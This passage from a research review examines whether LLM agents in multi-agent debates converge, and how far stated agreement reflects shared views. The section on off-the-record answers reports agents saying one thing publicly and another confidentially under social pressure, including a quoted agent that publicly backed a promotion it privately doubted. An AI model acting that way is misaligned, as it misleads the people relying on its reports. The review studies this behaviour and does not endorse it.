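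A separate result, that mixing models improves scores, also depends largely on the Erdős problem. Across three tasks, mixed proposers scored 0.188 higher than same-model proposers. Without the Erdős problem, the advantage was only 0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.109 to +0.139). The paper acknowledges this second dependence.

### Did the solutions become more alike?

The main text of *The Interaction Tax* reports that the average distance between agents' solutions fell by about 27%, from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 afterwards. But according to the appendix, both numbers come from mixture-of-agents with mixed models, the first without the final merging step and the second with it. The proposers in that procedure never read one another's solutions, so the fall reflects the merging. For Debate, the average distance was 0.312, almost the same as for the separate proposals.

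Round-by-round measurements offer some support for convergence. In mixed-model debates on difference bases, the distance between successive solutions fell from 0.956 at the first revision to 0.479 at the next. In same-model debates, it fell only from 0.950 to 0.891. Molecule design showed a similar but weaker pattern. But this measure compares each solution with the one before it, so it shows how much solutions changed at each step, not whether two agents' solutions came to match.

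The paper attributes the fall to agents reading one another's full solutions at the third step. But in its description of Debate, the agents exchange critiques for two rounds, and then a separate agent merges their proposals. The third step may therefore be the merger, and the distance would also be small if the merging agent copied one of the proposals.

When a task calls for one good solution, copying a peer's better one improves the result. In one debate on difference bases, an agent replaced an unusual fractal-like idea with a standard construction, and the score improved from 597 to 157 (lower is better). The merging agent in mixture-of-agents copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time on five of seven tasks, which is about what a sensible selector would do.

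This defense works only if the copied solution really is better and the search is nearly over. In mixed-model debates on difference bases, the score improved from 889 to 72 after the first exchange of critiques and then worsened to 274. If agents will keep searching, copying may also lead them to abandon an approach that scores poorly now but has more room to improve.

The content of an exchange may matter more than its amount. In one task, agents had to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed-model debates produced a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two of ten for same-model debates. In another task, agents had to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced. Mixed-model debates failed in all ten runs, while same-model debates succeeded in six. Ann and colleagues suggest that critique helps when the broken rule is easy to find, as with an overweight knapsack,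 but two tasks are too few to confirm this.

### Opinions expressed as probabilities

When no answer is correct, agents have no better solution to copy. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) asked five GPT-4o agents with different personas to assess gender stereotypes about jobs, but gave them no specific text to judge. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 100% among five labels, such as "neutral" and "stereotype reinforcing". Liu measured how far each agent moved from its previous position using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

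The main result is the ratio of average movement in a given condition to average movement among isolated agents. When agents received the group's average, the ratio was 0.170/0.212, or 0.80, so they moved about 20% less. Without communication, it was 0.98. With Wikipedia text of equal length in place of the peers' views, it was 1.08. The Wikipedia text is a better control for length than Bertalanič and Fortuna's, and it shows that extra text alone did not reduce movement.

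But the ratio measures how far each agent drifted, not how close the agents were to one another. Liu compared the agents directly in a smaller set of ten runs. Their cosine similarity was above 0.97 when they communicated and between 0.55 and 0.81 when they didn't.

A more serious problem is that the prompts told agents how to combine the views, for example by giving their own earlier answer 60% of the weight and the group's average 40%. Suppose two agents put 20% and 80% on "neutral", and each treats the other's answer as the group's average. If both follow the instruction, their next answers are 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44% and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 12 from the averaging alone. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o tends to follow an instruction to average, but it may show nothing about what GPT-4o would do if it only read its peers' answers.

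The prompts also repeated each agent's own earlier position, which could have kept its answers stable even without peers. No condition included the position and the weighting instruction but left out the group's average. In groups of three, the ratio was above 1, so the direction of the result was not the same at every group size.

Another of Liu's tests suggests that peers' views influence an agent only while they are in its input. When the program supplied the group's average in some rounds and removed it in others, movement averaged 0.046 in rounds with it and 0.116 in rounds without it. The second figure is close to that of agents that never communicated.

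### Values in a survey

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealand identities and had them answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. In the next round, each agent saw the other four agents' answers to a question before answering it again. The researchers told each agent only that it "may consider" those answers and did not instruct it to average them.

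The researchers measured value diversity as the average distance between two agents' answers, on a scale where 100 means opposite extremes on every question. For two agents with answers x and y, the formula is

Diversity = 100 × √[Σ(xₖ − yₖ)²] / √[ΣΔₖ²]

where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k. If two agents answer two four-point questions with (1, 4) and (3, 4), their diversity is 100 × √4 / √18, or about 47.

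Reading one another's answers for one round lowered diversity in all six systems tested, each running on a different model, by an average of 1.27 points. The agents kept seeing one another's answers over five rounds, and no system returned to its original level. The drop is small compared with the starting levels, which ranged from about 20 to 36 across the 18 models in the main study.

The study compares answers from before and after agents saw their peers' outputs, but it has no control group that answered twice without seeing them. This control matters less here than it would in a debate, because the prompt did not show agents their own earlier answers or ask them to reconsider. A second round without peers would just repeat the first request. Individual answers would vary at random, but there is no reason to expect diversity to fall in all six systems.

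It is less clear that the agents' values moved closer. Some of the measured diversity is random variation, since five agents with the same Chinese identity still had diversity scores between 4.6 and 15.2, depending on the model. Seeing a list of answers may have made the agents' replies less random without changing the views they typically expressed. A condition in which agents read irrelevant text would have helped to test this.

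### Wording in a ranked feed

In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) simulated a small social network and fixed their main analysis before seeing the results. Twelve agents with different personas wrote short posts on a policy question, such as whether platforms should label AI-generated content, and voted on one another's posts. In the feed condition, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the control condition, agents wrote the same number of posts but saw only the topic.

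After six rounds, posts in the feed condition were more alike in wording. The measure was the cosine similarity of word counts, on a scale from 0 to 1, with rarer words given more weight. The increase was 0.0082 for four small models (95% confidence interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and 0.0109 for three somewhat larger ones (0.0069 to 0.0151). Both intervals exclude zero. The effect was positive for six of the seven models and slightly negative for Gemma 4 E4B.

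This convergence is real but tiny, and it concerns vocabulary. Agents can pick up a phrase from a post to argue against it. Usman and Williamson also tracked the agents' positions. With the four small models, agents that started on one designated side of the question were 3.9 percentage points less likely to stay there in the feed condition. Most of that drop came from Qwen 3.5 4B, which fell 12.5 points. For the larger models the drop was 1.0 point and could easily be chance.

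The control shows that the feed caused the change in wording, but not whether the posts themselves or their ranking did so. The agents saw other agents' posts ranked by likes, and no group saw the posts in random order.

In a separate comparison, every agent saw one post per round arguing for a chosen side. The posts came either from a single hostile account or from four such accounts in rotation. With the amount of exposure held equal, four accounts did not reliably shift opinions more than one did.

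### Which kinds of exposure have causal support?

The evidence that reading one another's outputs causes agents to converge is strongest for bare answers to questions with fixed options. When Hao and colleagues changed only the answers attributed to peers, GPT-4o's own answers changed substantially. When answers came with reasoning, agreement rose among Qwen and Llama agents in a controlled comparison, which is good evidence of a causal effect, but Ministral was an exception.

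Ranked posts have been shown to change agents' wording, but any effect on their opinions is model-specific. Reading survey answers probably reduces the measured diversity of values slightly. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* can't establish whether seeing a group's average view has a similar effect, because it includes an averaging instruction.

The evidence that reading one another's outputs causes agents to converge is weakest when those outputs are complete solutions. A direct test would give each agent in a mixed team either a peer's full solution, an unrelated solution of equal length, or only its own earlier work. It would then measure the distance between the agents' next solutions before anyone merges them.

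## Which other conditions make convergence more likely?

Agents can be alike before they exchange any messages. Once they do, their roles, their number and the links between them may affect how quickly they agree and what they agree on. Studies of these conditions measure different outcomes, so a condition that makes a group's texts more alike doesn't necessarily make the group unanimous more often.

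### Shared models and training

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. The models had no contact with one another, and each answered every request 50 times. Among the 25 models covered in detail in the main paper, the average cosine similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" in describing a line of iPhone cases. Answers from the same model were usually even more similar.

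Whether these scores are high depends on how similar answers with different ideas would score. Random pairs from the whole pool of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of them answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected answers from people, so we don't know how varied human answers to these requests would be.

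The best-known example is a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, while weavers appeared in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. If five agents each drew an answer at random from that pool, all five would mention a river about a third of the time. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

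Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of interpreting embeddings, because it is clear whether two models picked the same wrong option. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often do, and more accurate models do so more often. Some of these matches have an obvious cause, such as one Llama model being built on another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

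In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That average may be somewhat too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, since a single model always matches itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found confident errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, but it compared them on only 46 questions.

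Such figures depend on what a study divides by. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. At least one is wrong on 40 of them, both are wrong on 15, and on 12 they give the same wrong answer. They match on 80% of the questions that both miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all the questions that at least one model misses, which would give 30% here. Either way, the two models would start a debate already agreeing on a wrong answer for 12 of the 100 questions.

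Mixing models can add variety once agents talk. Chen and colleagues had groups of three agents write research proposals and computed the Vendi score, the effective number of different ideas, for the proposals on each topic. Groups playing experts from different fields scored 2.20 when all three agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.94 when they ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups playing first-year PhD students appeared to gain nothing, scoring 2.76 with the single model and 2.64 with the mix.

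That comparison was uneven because the mixed groups wrote 25 proposals on each of 5 topics, while the single-model groups wrote 50 on each of 20. Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of texts. In a second, larger test with equal numbers, the mixed PhD groups scored 3.40 and beat the single-model groups on 19 of 20 topics. This result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that mixing models doesn't help PhD groups. Kong and colleagues' mixed groups gained no reliable variety, but their conversations were much longer and had no task.

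### Rank and roles

Chen and colleagues also compared five kinds of group, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each kind held 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics, which produced 1,000 proposals per setting. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the quality of 60 proposals from each kind of group, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Group | Vendi score, all topics together | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
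| First-year PhD students as equals | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The PhD groups had the most varied proposals and the lowest overall quality, although the quality scores differed far less than the Vendi scores. The expert groups' proposals rated higher for novelty (8.02 against 6.48) but lower for workability. A developer might therefore prefer the expert groups for one strong proposal and the PhD groups for a wide pool. The same model wrote and rated the proposals, so the small gaps in quality deserve little weight.

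The gap in variety is also smaller within single topics, where the PhD groups scored 2.76 and the experts 2.20. That reduces the PhD groups' lead from 74% to 25%. The scores in the table pool proposals on 20 topics, so they partly measure how much a group's proposals differ from one topic to another.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to authority, but the table doesn't fit that explanation well. The expert groups had no designated leader and still scored lowest, while the groups with a leader came second. The expert roles may themselves have narrowed the ideas. On neuroscience, the expert groups kept recombining multi-scale modeling, synaptic plasticity and clinical applications, perhaps because the same fields had to contribute in every session. Across all topics, the expert groups' 924 titles contained 729 different words, while 632 titles from the PhD groups contained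 958.

The transcripts give stronger evidence that leaders make convergence more likely. Collaborators' turns had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, whereas later turns in the PhD groups had an average similarity of 0.44 to the first speaker's. In one session, the leader assigned one collaborator to neuroimaging and the other to its limits and ethics, and the final proposal was about neuroimaging. Collaborators stayed close to the leader's plan, but they may have been following instructions about what to cover rather than changing their minds.

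The paper's figures conflict on whether groups of senior researchers score higher with or without a leader. At the usual randomness setting, an appendix gives the leaderless groups a within-topic score of 3.09, above the leader-led groups' 2.29. But the comparison with mixed-model groups implies a score of only 1.66 for what appears to be the same leaderless baseline, which would reverse the result. In new runs at a lower and a higher randomness setting, the leaderless groups scored 3.39 and 3.45, and the leader-led groups scored 2.79 both times, which supports the appendix figure.

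Seniority without hierarchy did not reduce variety. When Chen and colleagues put agents in flat groups of equals and varied only their rank and the tone of their instructions, variety scores averaged 3.02 for senior agents and 2.89 for junior ones. The senior average includes the disputed 3.09. The other senior setting scored 2.95, close to the 2.90 and 2.87 of the two junior settings. In another experiment, where all agents saw the whole conversation, the gap was much larger, with senior groups scoring 3.13 and junior groups 2.24. A label such as "senior researcher" therefore has no fixed effect on variety.

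Ideas became more varied within a session and were too alike only across sessions, so none of these scores measures a decline during a conversation. A developer could see many new ideas in one session of an expert group and still get nearly the same proposal from the next.

### Group size

When Chen and colleagues increased the number of agents from three to seven, the Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47. They took this as a sign that new agents increasingly overlap with existing ones.

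Most of the fall in the score per agent comes from dividing by the number of agents. The Vendi score itself rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with increases on 17 of the 20 topics. If it had stayed at 3.09, the score per agent would still have dropped to 0.44. There is also no clear reason for the division, because every group, whatever its size, wrote one proposal per session, and the score compares 50 finished proposals from separate sessions, not the contributions of individual agents.

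Larger groups in the experiment therefore produced a slightly wider range of proposals at a much higher cost, but the experiment does not show that they converged more. Larger groups can even find it harder to agree, as Berdoz and colleagues found when agents had to settle on an arbitrary number.

### The relationships agents are told they have

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave agents "relational priors" before a debate began. A relational prior is a statement in an agent's instructions that gives each pair of agents a score, usually 1 or −1 in this study. The score could describe how favorably the agents regard each other (Attitude), how far they believe each other's statements (Trust) or how they respond to each other's proposals (Influence).

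The debates had three agents and three rounds. One team combined three small GPT models, and the other combined Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers kept three results apart:

- **Consensus rate:** the share of initially disputed questions on which all three agents finish with the same answer.
- **Consensus correctness:** the share of those new agreements that are right.
- **Accuracy:** the share of all questions on which the final majority vote is right.

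The largest published contrast comes from the second team's test on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Changing all the Influence scores from −1 to 1 raised the consensus rate from 33.8% to 76.9%. Consensus correctness fell from 66.9% to 58.4%, so agreement became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. Together, these rates imply that correct agreements rose from about 23% to 45% of the disputed questions, and wrong ones from 11% to 32%.

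Most of the extra wrong agreements must have come from wrong majorities that won over the third agent or from debates that began with three different answers. Correct majorities rarely gave way in either condition, doing so in 2.8% and 1.9% of the cases in which two agents had started with the right answer. When a wrong majority becomes unanimous, the majority vote stays the same, so consensus correctness can fall without any loss of accuracy. For this team, accuracy rose between the two conditions.

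Much of the 43-point difference in consensus comes from the negative scores lowering it. On this dataset, fully negative relations cut this team's consensus rate by 41% to 54% compared with instructions that didn't mention relationships. Without such statements, the rate must therefore have been between about 57% and 74%, and positive Influence added roughly 3 to 20 points. The wording for Influence also told agents to "follow their lead" or to act as contrarians, so part of the effect is probably agents simply following instructions, as with the averaging instruction in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*.

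Positive relations did not reliably increase agreement on opinion questions either, compared with no statement about relations. They increased it in the second team for Attitude and Trust but not for Influence, and they never increased it in the GPT team. On questions with right answers, positive relations lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered both consensus and accuracy in all 12, compared with no statement.

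Agreement is sometimes the goal, as in another simulation by Shen and colleagues, where agents share a stock of fish that collapses if they catch too many. Groups with fully positive relations usually preserved the stock better than groups with fully negative ones, because the agents had to coordinate to limit their catch.

### Links between agents

The communication topology determines which agents can read which others. To predict its effects, researchers often start with Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, including its own.

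Suppose three agents put the probability of a claim at 90%, 30% and 0%. If they all read one another and weight every opinion equally, all three reach 40% after one round. If the first and third agents can't read each other, the first averages 90 and 30 and moves to 60%, the middle agent still moves to 40%, and the third moves to 15%. The gap between the outer two shrinks from 90 points to 45 and halves again in every later round. The group eventually settles at about 38.6%, slightly below 40% because the middle agent's initial estimate of 30% counts for more.

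Removing a link slowed agreement considerably but barely changed the answer. In DeGroot's model, the links mostly set the speed, and the starting opinions set the destination. The speed follows from the table of weights that the agents give one another. The second-largest eigenvalue of that table, λ₂, is roughly the share of disagreement that survives each round, and the time it takes for disagreement to halve is

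t = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

In the example, λ₂ is 0 with all links present and 0.5 with one removed. A λ₂ of 0.5 gives a halving time of one round, while a λ₂ of 0.9 would give about 6.6 rounds.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, January 2026) tested both predictions. The researchers gave each of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash a starting position for, neutral on or against a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism. In each of 80 rounds, every agent read its neighbors' statements and wrote a new one. Another model scored every statement, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

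As predicted, agents with more links converged faster, and the measured halving times closely followed the formula. However, DeGroot's model predicted the correct final position ("for", "neutral" or "against") in only 32% of cases, no better than guessing. Groups tended to move against Bitcoin even if most agents had started in favor, and toward veganism even if most had started against it.

The close fit on speed partly reflects how well agents followed instructions, because they were told how much weight to give their own earlier view. If all 20 agents read one another and each gives 80% of the weight to its own earlier view, λ₂ is about 0.79 and disagreement halves in 2.9 rounds. At 60%, it halves in 1.3 rounds with the same links. When the researchers removed the numerical weights, agents finished about twice as far apart, with an average standard deviation of 0.165 instead of 0.083.

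Two other studies support the finding on speed. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), populations had to settle on one of two words. With the QwQ, GPT and Phi models, fully connected populations were always the fastest. The pattern was less regular with Llama, and the order was reversed for three pairs of words. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents agreed sooner when there were more links between them and when they gave less weight to their own views.

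Chen and colleagues also conclude that dense communication speeds premature convergence, but their evidence for this is weak because they compared discussion procedures and did not gradually increase the number of links. In one controlled comparison, senior researchers who always saw the whole conversation produced more varied proposals than those who wrote their first contributions without seeing anyone else's (3.13 against 2.67). There was almost no difference for PhD students.

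### Does topology matter or not?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, seems to contradict all this. Dhayalkar gave eight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, a stated probability for a claim and then a single peer's estimate, and measured how the models revised theirs. The effective weight on the peer is

w = (new estimate − old estimate) / (peer's estimate − old estimate)

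The weight w is how far an agent moves toward its peer's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between them. If an agent at 40% hears 80% from a peer and moves to 60%, w is 0.5, which is ordinary averaging. If it overshoots the peer and lands at 90%, w is 1.25, and if it moves away to 30%, w is −0.25. DeGroot's model allows only values from 0 to 1, but 22% to 68% of new estimates, depending on the language model, fell outside the range between the two old ones.

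Peers don't explain all of this, because the models also changed their estimates when Dhayalkar only asked them to reconsider. If we count only the new estimates that left the range in the opposite direction from those solo changes, the share falls to between 4% and 38%, which still shows that these models don't simply average.

Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the population's final average. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final estimate for false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

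These results concern where a group ends up, while the convergence results of Yazici and colleagues concern how fast it gets there. The title's claim is therefore too broad, since a network could determine how soon a group converges without affecting its final opinion. DeGroot's model itself predicts that the network has only a small effect on the final opinion when agents' starting opinions are unrelated to their places in the network, as the 40% and 38.6% in the example suggest. However, the starting average often failed to predict the final one, which does count against the model. For the two smallest Qwen models, populations that started at 30% and at 70% finished in the same place.

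Extra links also gave agents more to read in only one of the two experiments. Yazici and colleagues' agents read all their neighbors in every round, while Dhayalkar's simulated agents read one randomly chosen neighbor per round, however many they had. The two papers also use the symbol λ₂ for different quantities. For Yazici and colleagues, a smaller λ₂ means faster agreement. Dhayalkar uses it for algebraic connectivity, which classical theory links to faster agreement when it is larger.

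The two studies disagree about the update rule. Yazici and colleagues found that averaging predicts how fast disagreement fades in a whole group, while Dhayalkar found that it misdescribes many individual updates. Both findings can be true if the deviations from averaging mostly push agents in the same direction. Suppose every agent in the three-agent example adds 5 points after averaging. The gap between the outer agents still halves each round, but the whole group climbs toward 100%. It is unknown whether this explains the results for Gemini, because Dhayalkar did not test that model or measure the speed of convergence.

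### Leanings on the topic

Both network studies found that agents tend to drift toward a position the model already favors. How harmful this is depends on whether the drift is toward the truth. In Dhayalkar's tests, an exchange with a peer raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimates by an average of 0.19 for true claims and lowered them by 0.09 for false ones. Qwen2.5 1.5B's estimates rose by about 0.10 for both, so it became more likely to agree with a claim whether or not the claim was true.

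Small drifts add up over many exchanges. For four of the eight models, simulated populations usually ended up believing false claims, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was one of the four, but the 3-billion-parameter version rejected the claims, so size alone did not protect a model. However, the simulations covered only two false claims, and the agents exchanged numbers without reasons. Debaters who can explain why a claim is false might drift less.

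The wording of messages can also change where a group converges. Simulated populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 finished at an average of 0.30 when peers stated their estimates confidently, and at 0.61 when peers gave the same estimates but sounded unsure. Researchers who report where a group converged therefore need to specify the model and message format, because the links between agents and their starting opinions may not explain the result.

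### The conditions compared

The table also includes two conditions from earlier experiments: reading peers' answers, and a moderator who asks for common ground.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same or similar models | Answers are more alike before any contact, including wrong ones | Strong for shared errors; moderate for open-ended answers, which lack a human baseline |
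| Experts from different fields | Less varied proposals than groups of PhD students | Moderate; mainly one model and one type of task |
| A leader who assigns topics | Less varied proposals than leaderless senior groups | Moderate to weak; the paper's baseline figures conflict |
| Seniority without hierarchy | Little effect, or slightly more variety | Weak |
| Larger groups | Slightly more varied proposals; agreeing on a number is harder | Weak; few models and sizes |
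| Positive relationships | More consensus than negative ones on opinion questions; no reliable gain over saying nothing | Moderate; two teams of three agents |
| More links | Faster agreement with most models; little effect on the destination | Moderate for speed; moderate for destination, in small models |
| The model's leaning on the topic | Pulls the group toward one answer, sometimes whatever its starting opinions | Moderate; small or older models |
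| Reading peers' answers | Usually more agreement than revising alone | Strong for bare answers to fixed options; weak for complete solutions |
| A moderator who seeks common ground | More similar final statements | Weak; one experiment with one model |

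## Do agents that state the same answer hold the same view?

Agents that state the same answer may give different reasons for it, and some give a different answer when told their peers won't see it. Stated consensus can therefore overstate how far a group agrees. These experiments don't settle whether a language model holds views at all.

### Compliance and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, or going along with others outwardly, from private acceptance, or coming to hold the view oneself. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recalls testing the difference in the 1950s. Seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that went against their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Students who were strongly encouraged and promised a reward for supporting the message conformed most in their essays, but students with more freedom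 changed their attitudes more, as measured by questionnaires before and after.

In a later experiment, Black college students heard recorded interviews about school segregation. If the speaker seemed to have power over rewards and punishments, the students' attitudes shifted only on a questionnaire that the speaker would supposedly see. If the speaker seemed credible, their attitudes shifted whether or not the speaker would supposedly see their answers. Kelman calls the first process compliance and the second internalization. A third process, identification, falls between them, and in it people adopt a view to maintain a relationship that matters to how they see themselves.

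Researchers have used an LLM agent's reasoning text, its off-the-record answers, and its internal activations as substitutes for a private opinion. None of these is equivalent to a confidential questionnaire given to a person. A person brings the same memories and opinions to the questionnaire as to the group discussion, while an agent's off-the-record answer is an output from a different prompt.

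### Same answer, different reasons

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) compares the reasoning of agents that gave the same answer. In its opening example, three agents recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works, a difference that a vote would not show.

The main experiment used three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B and about 500 questions from each of two medical datasets, MedQA and MedThink-Bench. The agents answered each question alone, then once more after reading one another's work. For agents that shared the majority answer, a program matched each step of one agent's reasoning with the closest step in another's. It scored the matches by cosine similarity and used an entailment model to catch contradictions, which cosine scores often miss.

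After the debate, contradictions fell from 10.4% to 3.5% of the matched steps on MedQA and from 14.4% to 5.4% on MedThink-Bench. Similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 on MedQA and from 0.801 to 0.769 on MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang call this pattern the "consistency illusion" because the agents contradict one another less without reasoning more alike.

The effect is modest in most tests. On a score that combines similarity and contradictions, debate made no detectable difference on MedQA and a small one on MedThink-Bench. The difference was large only with Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 100 questions. After an ordinary debate, GPT-4o rated the alignment of agreeing agents' reasoning at 4.50 out of 5, so cases like the atropine example are probably unusual.

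Missing data make the fall in contradictions uncertain. After the debate, no two agents shared an answer on 15.2% of the MedQA questions, up from 0.4%, and the method can't score those questions. If all of them counted as fully contradictory, the contradiction rate would be 18.2%, above the 10.8% for agents that never debated. Wang and Yang acknowledge this reversal but consider the fall in the combined score robust, because it remains when they give the missing questions a low value of 0.50. But a low value can only make the fall larger, so this check doesn't test the finding.

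A stricter debate format, in which each agent had to name a medical fact behind every claim and respond to particular claims by its peers, had the opposite effect. Similarity on MedQA rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during the debate, and contradictions fell slightly. Wang and Yang interpret this as real alignment, though a researcher studying lost variety would count the same rise as funneling. Accuracy was lower than in ordinary debates, by 2.4 percentage points with Qwen and 6.0 points with Llama, but neither difference was statistically significant.

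### Four combinations of reasons and conclusions

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, sorted cases by whether agents' reasons were similar and whether their conclusions matched. Five agents running on one model decided whether to keep or remove each of 600 online comments. Their prompts emphasized different concerns, such as free expression or protection from harm. The comments came from a hate-speech dataset that preserves each human rater's judgment, so the researchers could also measure how much people disagreed:

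| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Same | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | 76 | 0.782 |

The agents reached the same decision on 142 comments, but their reasons counted as different on 83% of them. That share depends on the similarity threshold and on prompts that asked the agents to emphasize different things, so it isn't a general rate.

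People disagreed least about comments on which the agents reached the same decision for different reasons. Human disagreement was almost twice as high when the agents' reasons also matched. This is weak evidence against treating shared reasoning as extra confirmation, since the agents may be framing the case the same way. The proposed policy still lets software decide such cases automatically by default. That group had only 24 comments, so the result needs to be replicated.

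Wawer and Chudziak suggest that similar reasons with different decisions point to a conflict of values, while differences in both point to an ambiguous case. The human ratings for the two cases are close, at 0.782 and 0.751.

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) reports a second test, which used GPT-5.4-Nano and 1,000 comments. The four-way classification correlated with human disagreement slightly more strongly (0.41) than the dissimilarity of the reasons alone did (0.38). The agents judged each comment independently, so the test measures differences that exist before any discussion, not differences that a discussion conceals.

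### Answers off the record

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) came closer to Kelman's method by varying the audience. Two agents running on the same model debated for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles inclined them to opposite sides, but they were not told to agree or persuade. At each turn, the agent gave a confidential statement and a public one in separate calls, and only the public one entered the conversation.

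In some runs, the prompt gave one of the agents a reason to stay on good terms with its partner, such as a past favor or a future evaluation. This pressure made that agent's public and confidential decisions differ more often, in 39.9% of turns rather than 2.8%. When the added context instead favored the agent's original side, they differed in 0.5% of turns. The promise of confidentiality was the same in all these conditions, so it alone can't explain the gap.

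Under pressure, agents' public and off-the-record decisions differed in about 9% of turns with Claude Opus 4.6 and 91% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some agents gave their reasons off the record. In the promotion debate, one wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still considered the evidence for promotion insufficient.

The confidential answers also changed with the prompt. Without the added pressure, GPT-5.4 never agreed with its partner, publicly or confidentially. When the prompt mentioned future consequences, it agreed in 100% of public statements and 33.3% of confidential ones. The confidential answers therefore can't simply express a stable view that the model hides in public. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues likewise treat them as outputs to compare, not as evidence of what a model believes.

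The texts were much more alike than the decisions. After the researchers removed the decision labels, the average cosine similarity between public and confidential statements was 0.730 without added context and 0.660 under pressure. The 0.660 average includes the 60.1% of turns in which the decisions matched. If those pairs stayed at 0.730, the others would average (0.660 − 0.601 × 0.730) / 0.399, or about 0.55, a larger drop than the overall average shows. An entailment model assigned 19.4% of its probability to contradiction under pressure, up from 2.1% without added context.

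In larger groups, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found that 64% to 94% of agents with opposing private views conformed in public, depending on the model. YS prompted 16 of the 20 agents in each group to oppose a policy privately and to want to fit in, so asking for their private views mostly checked whether they followed the prompt. The scoring also counted a neutral public statement as conforming, even though it endorsed nothing. When YS removed the wish to fit in and the suggestion that other members supported the policy, rates stayed between 52% and 92%. Those two instructions therefore don't explain all of the conformity, but counting neutral statements might still inflate the rates.

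### Reading a fact that nobody states

The third substitute for a private view is the model's internal activity. Ni and Zou first tried to use this activity to read an agent's own multiple-choice answer while it was stating a different one. They checked the method on cases where a coordinator had told the agent which letter to report. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so it couldn't detect a difference known to exist.

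They therefore looked for a fact that the answer depends on but that nobody in the conversation states:

1. The agent completes a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The answer is Madrid, and the unstated link, or "bridge", is Spain. Only agents that answer correctly continue.
2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. It belongs to another true fact, whose bridge is Italy, and the peers don't mention Italy either.
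3. The software asks the agent to complete the statement again, with its first answer still visible.
4. Just as the agent's second answer begins, the researchers check whether its internal state still carries "Spain".

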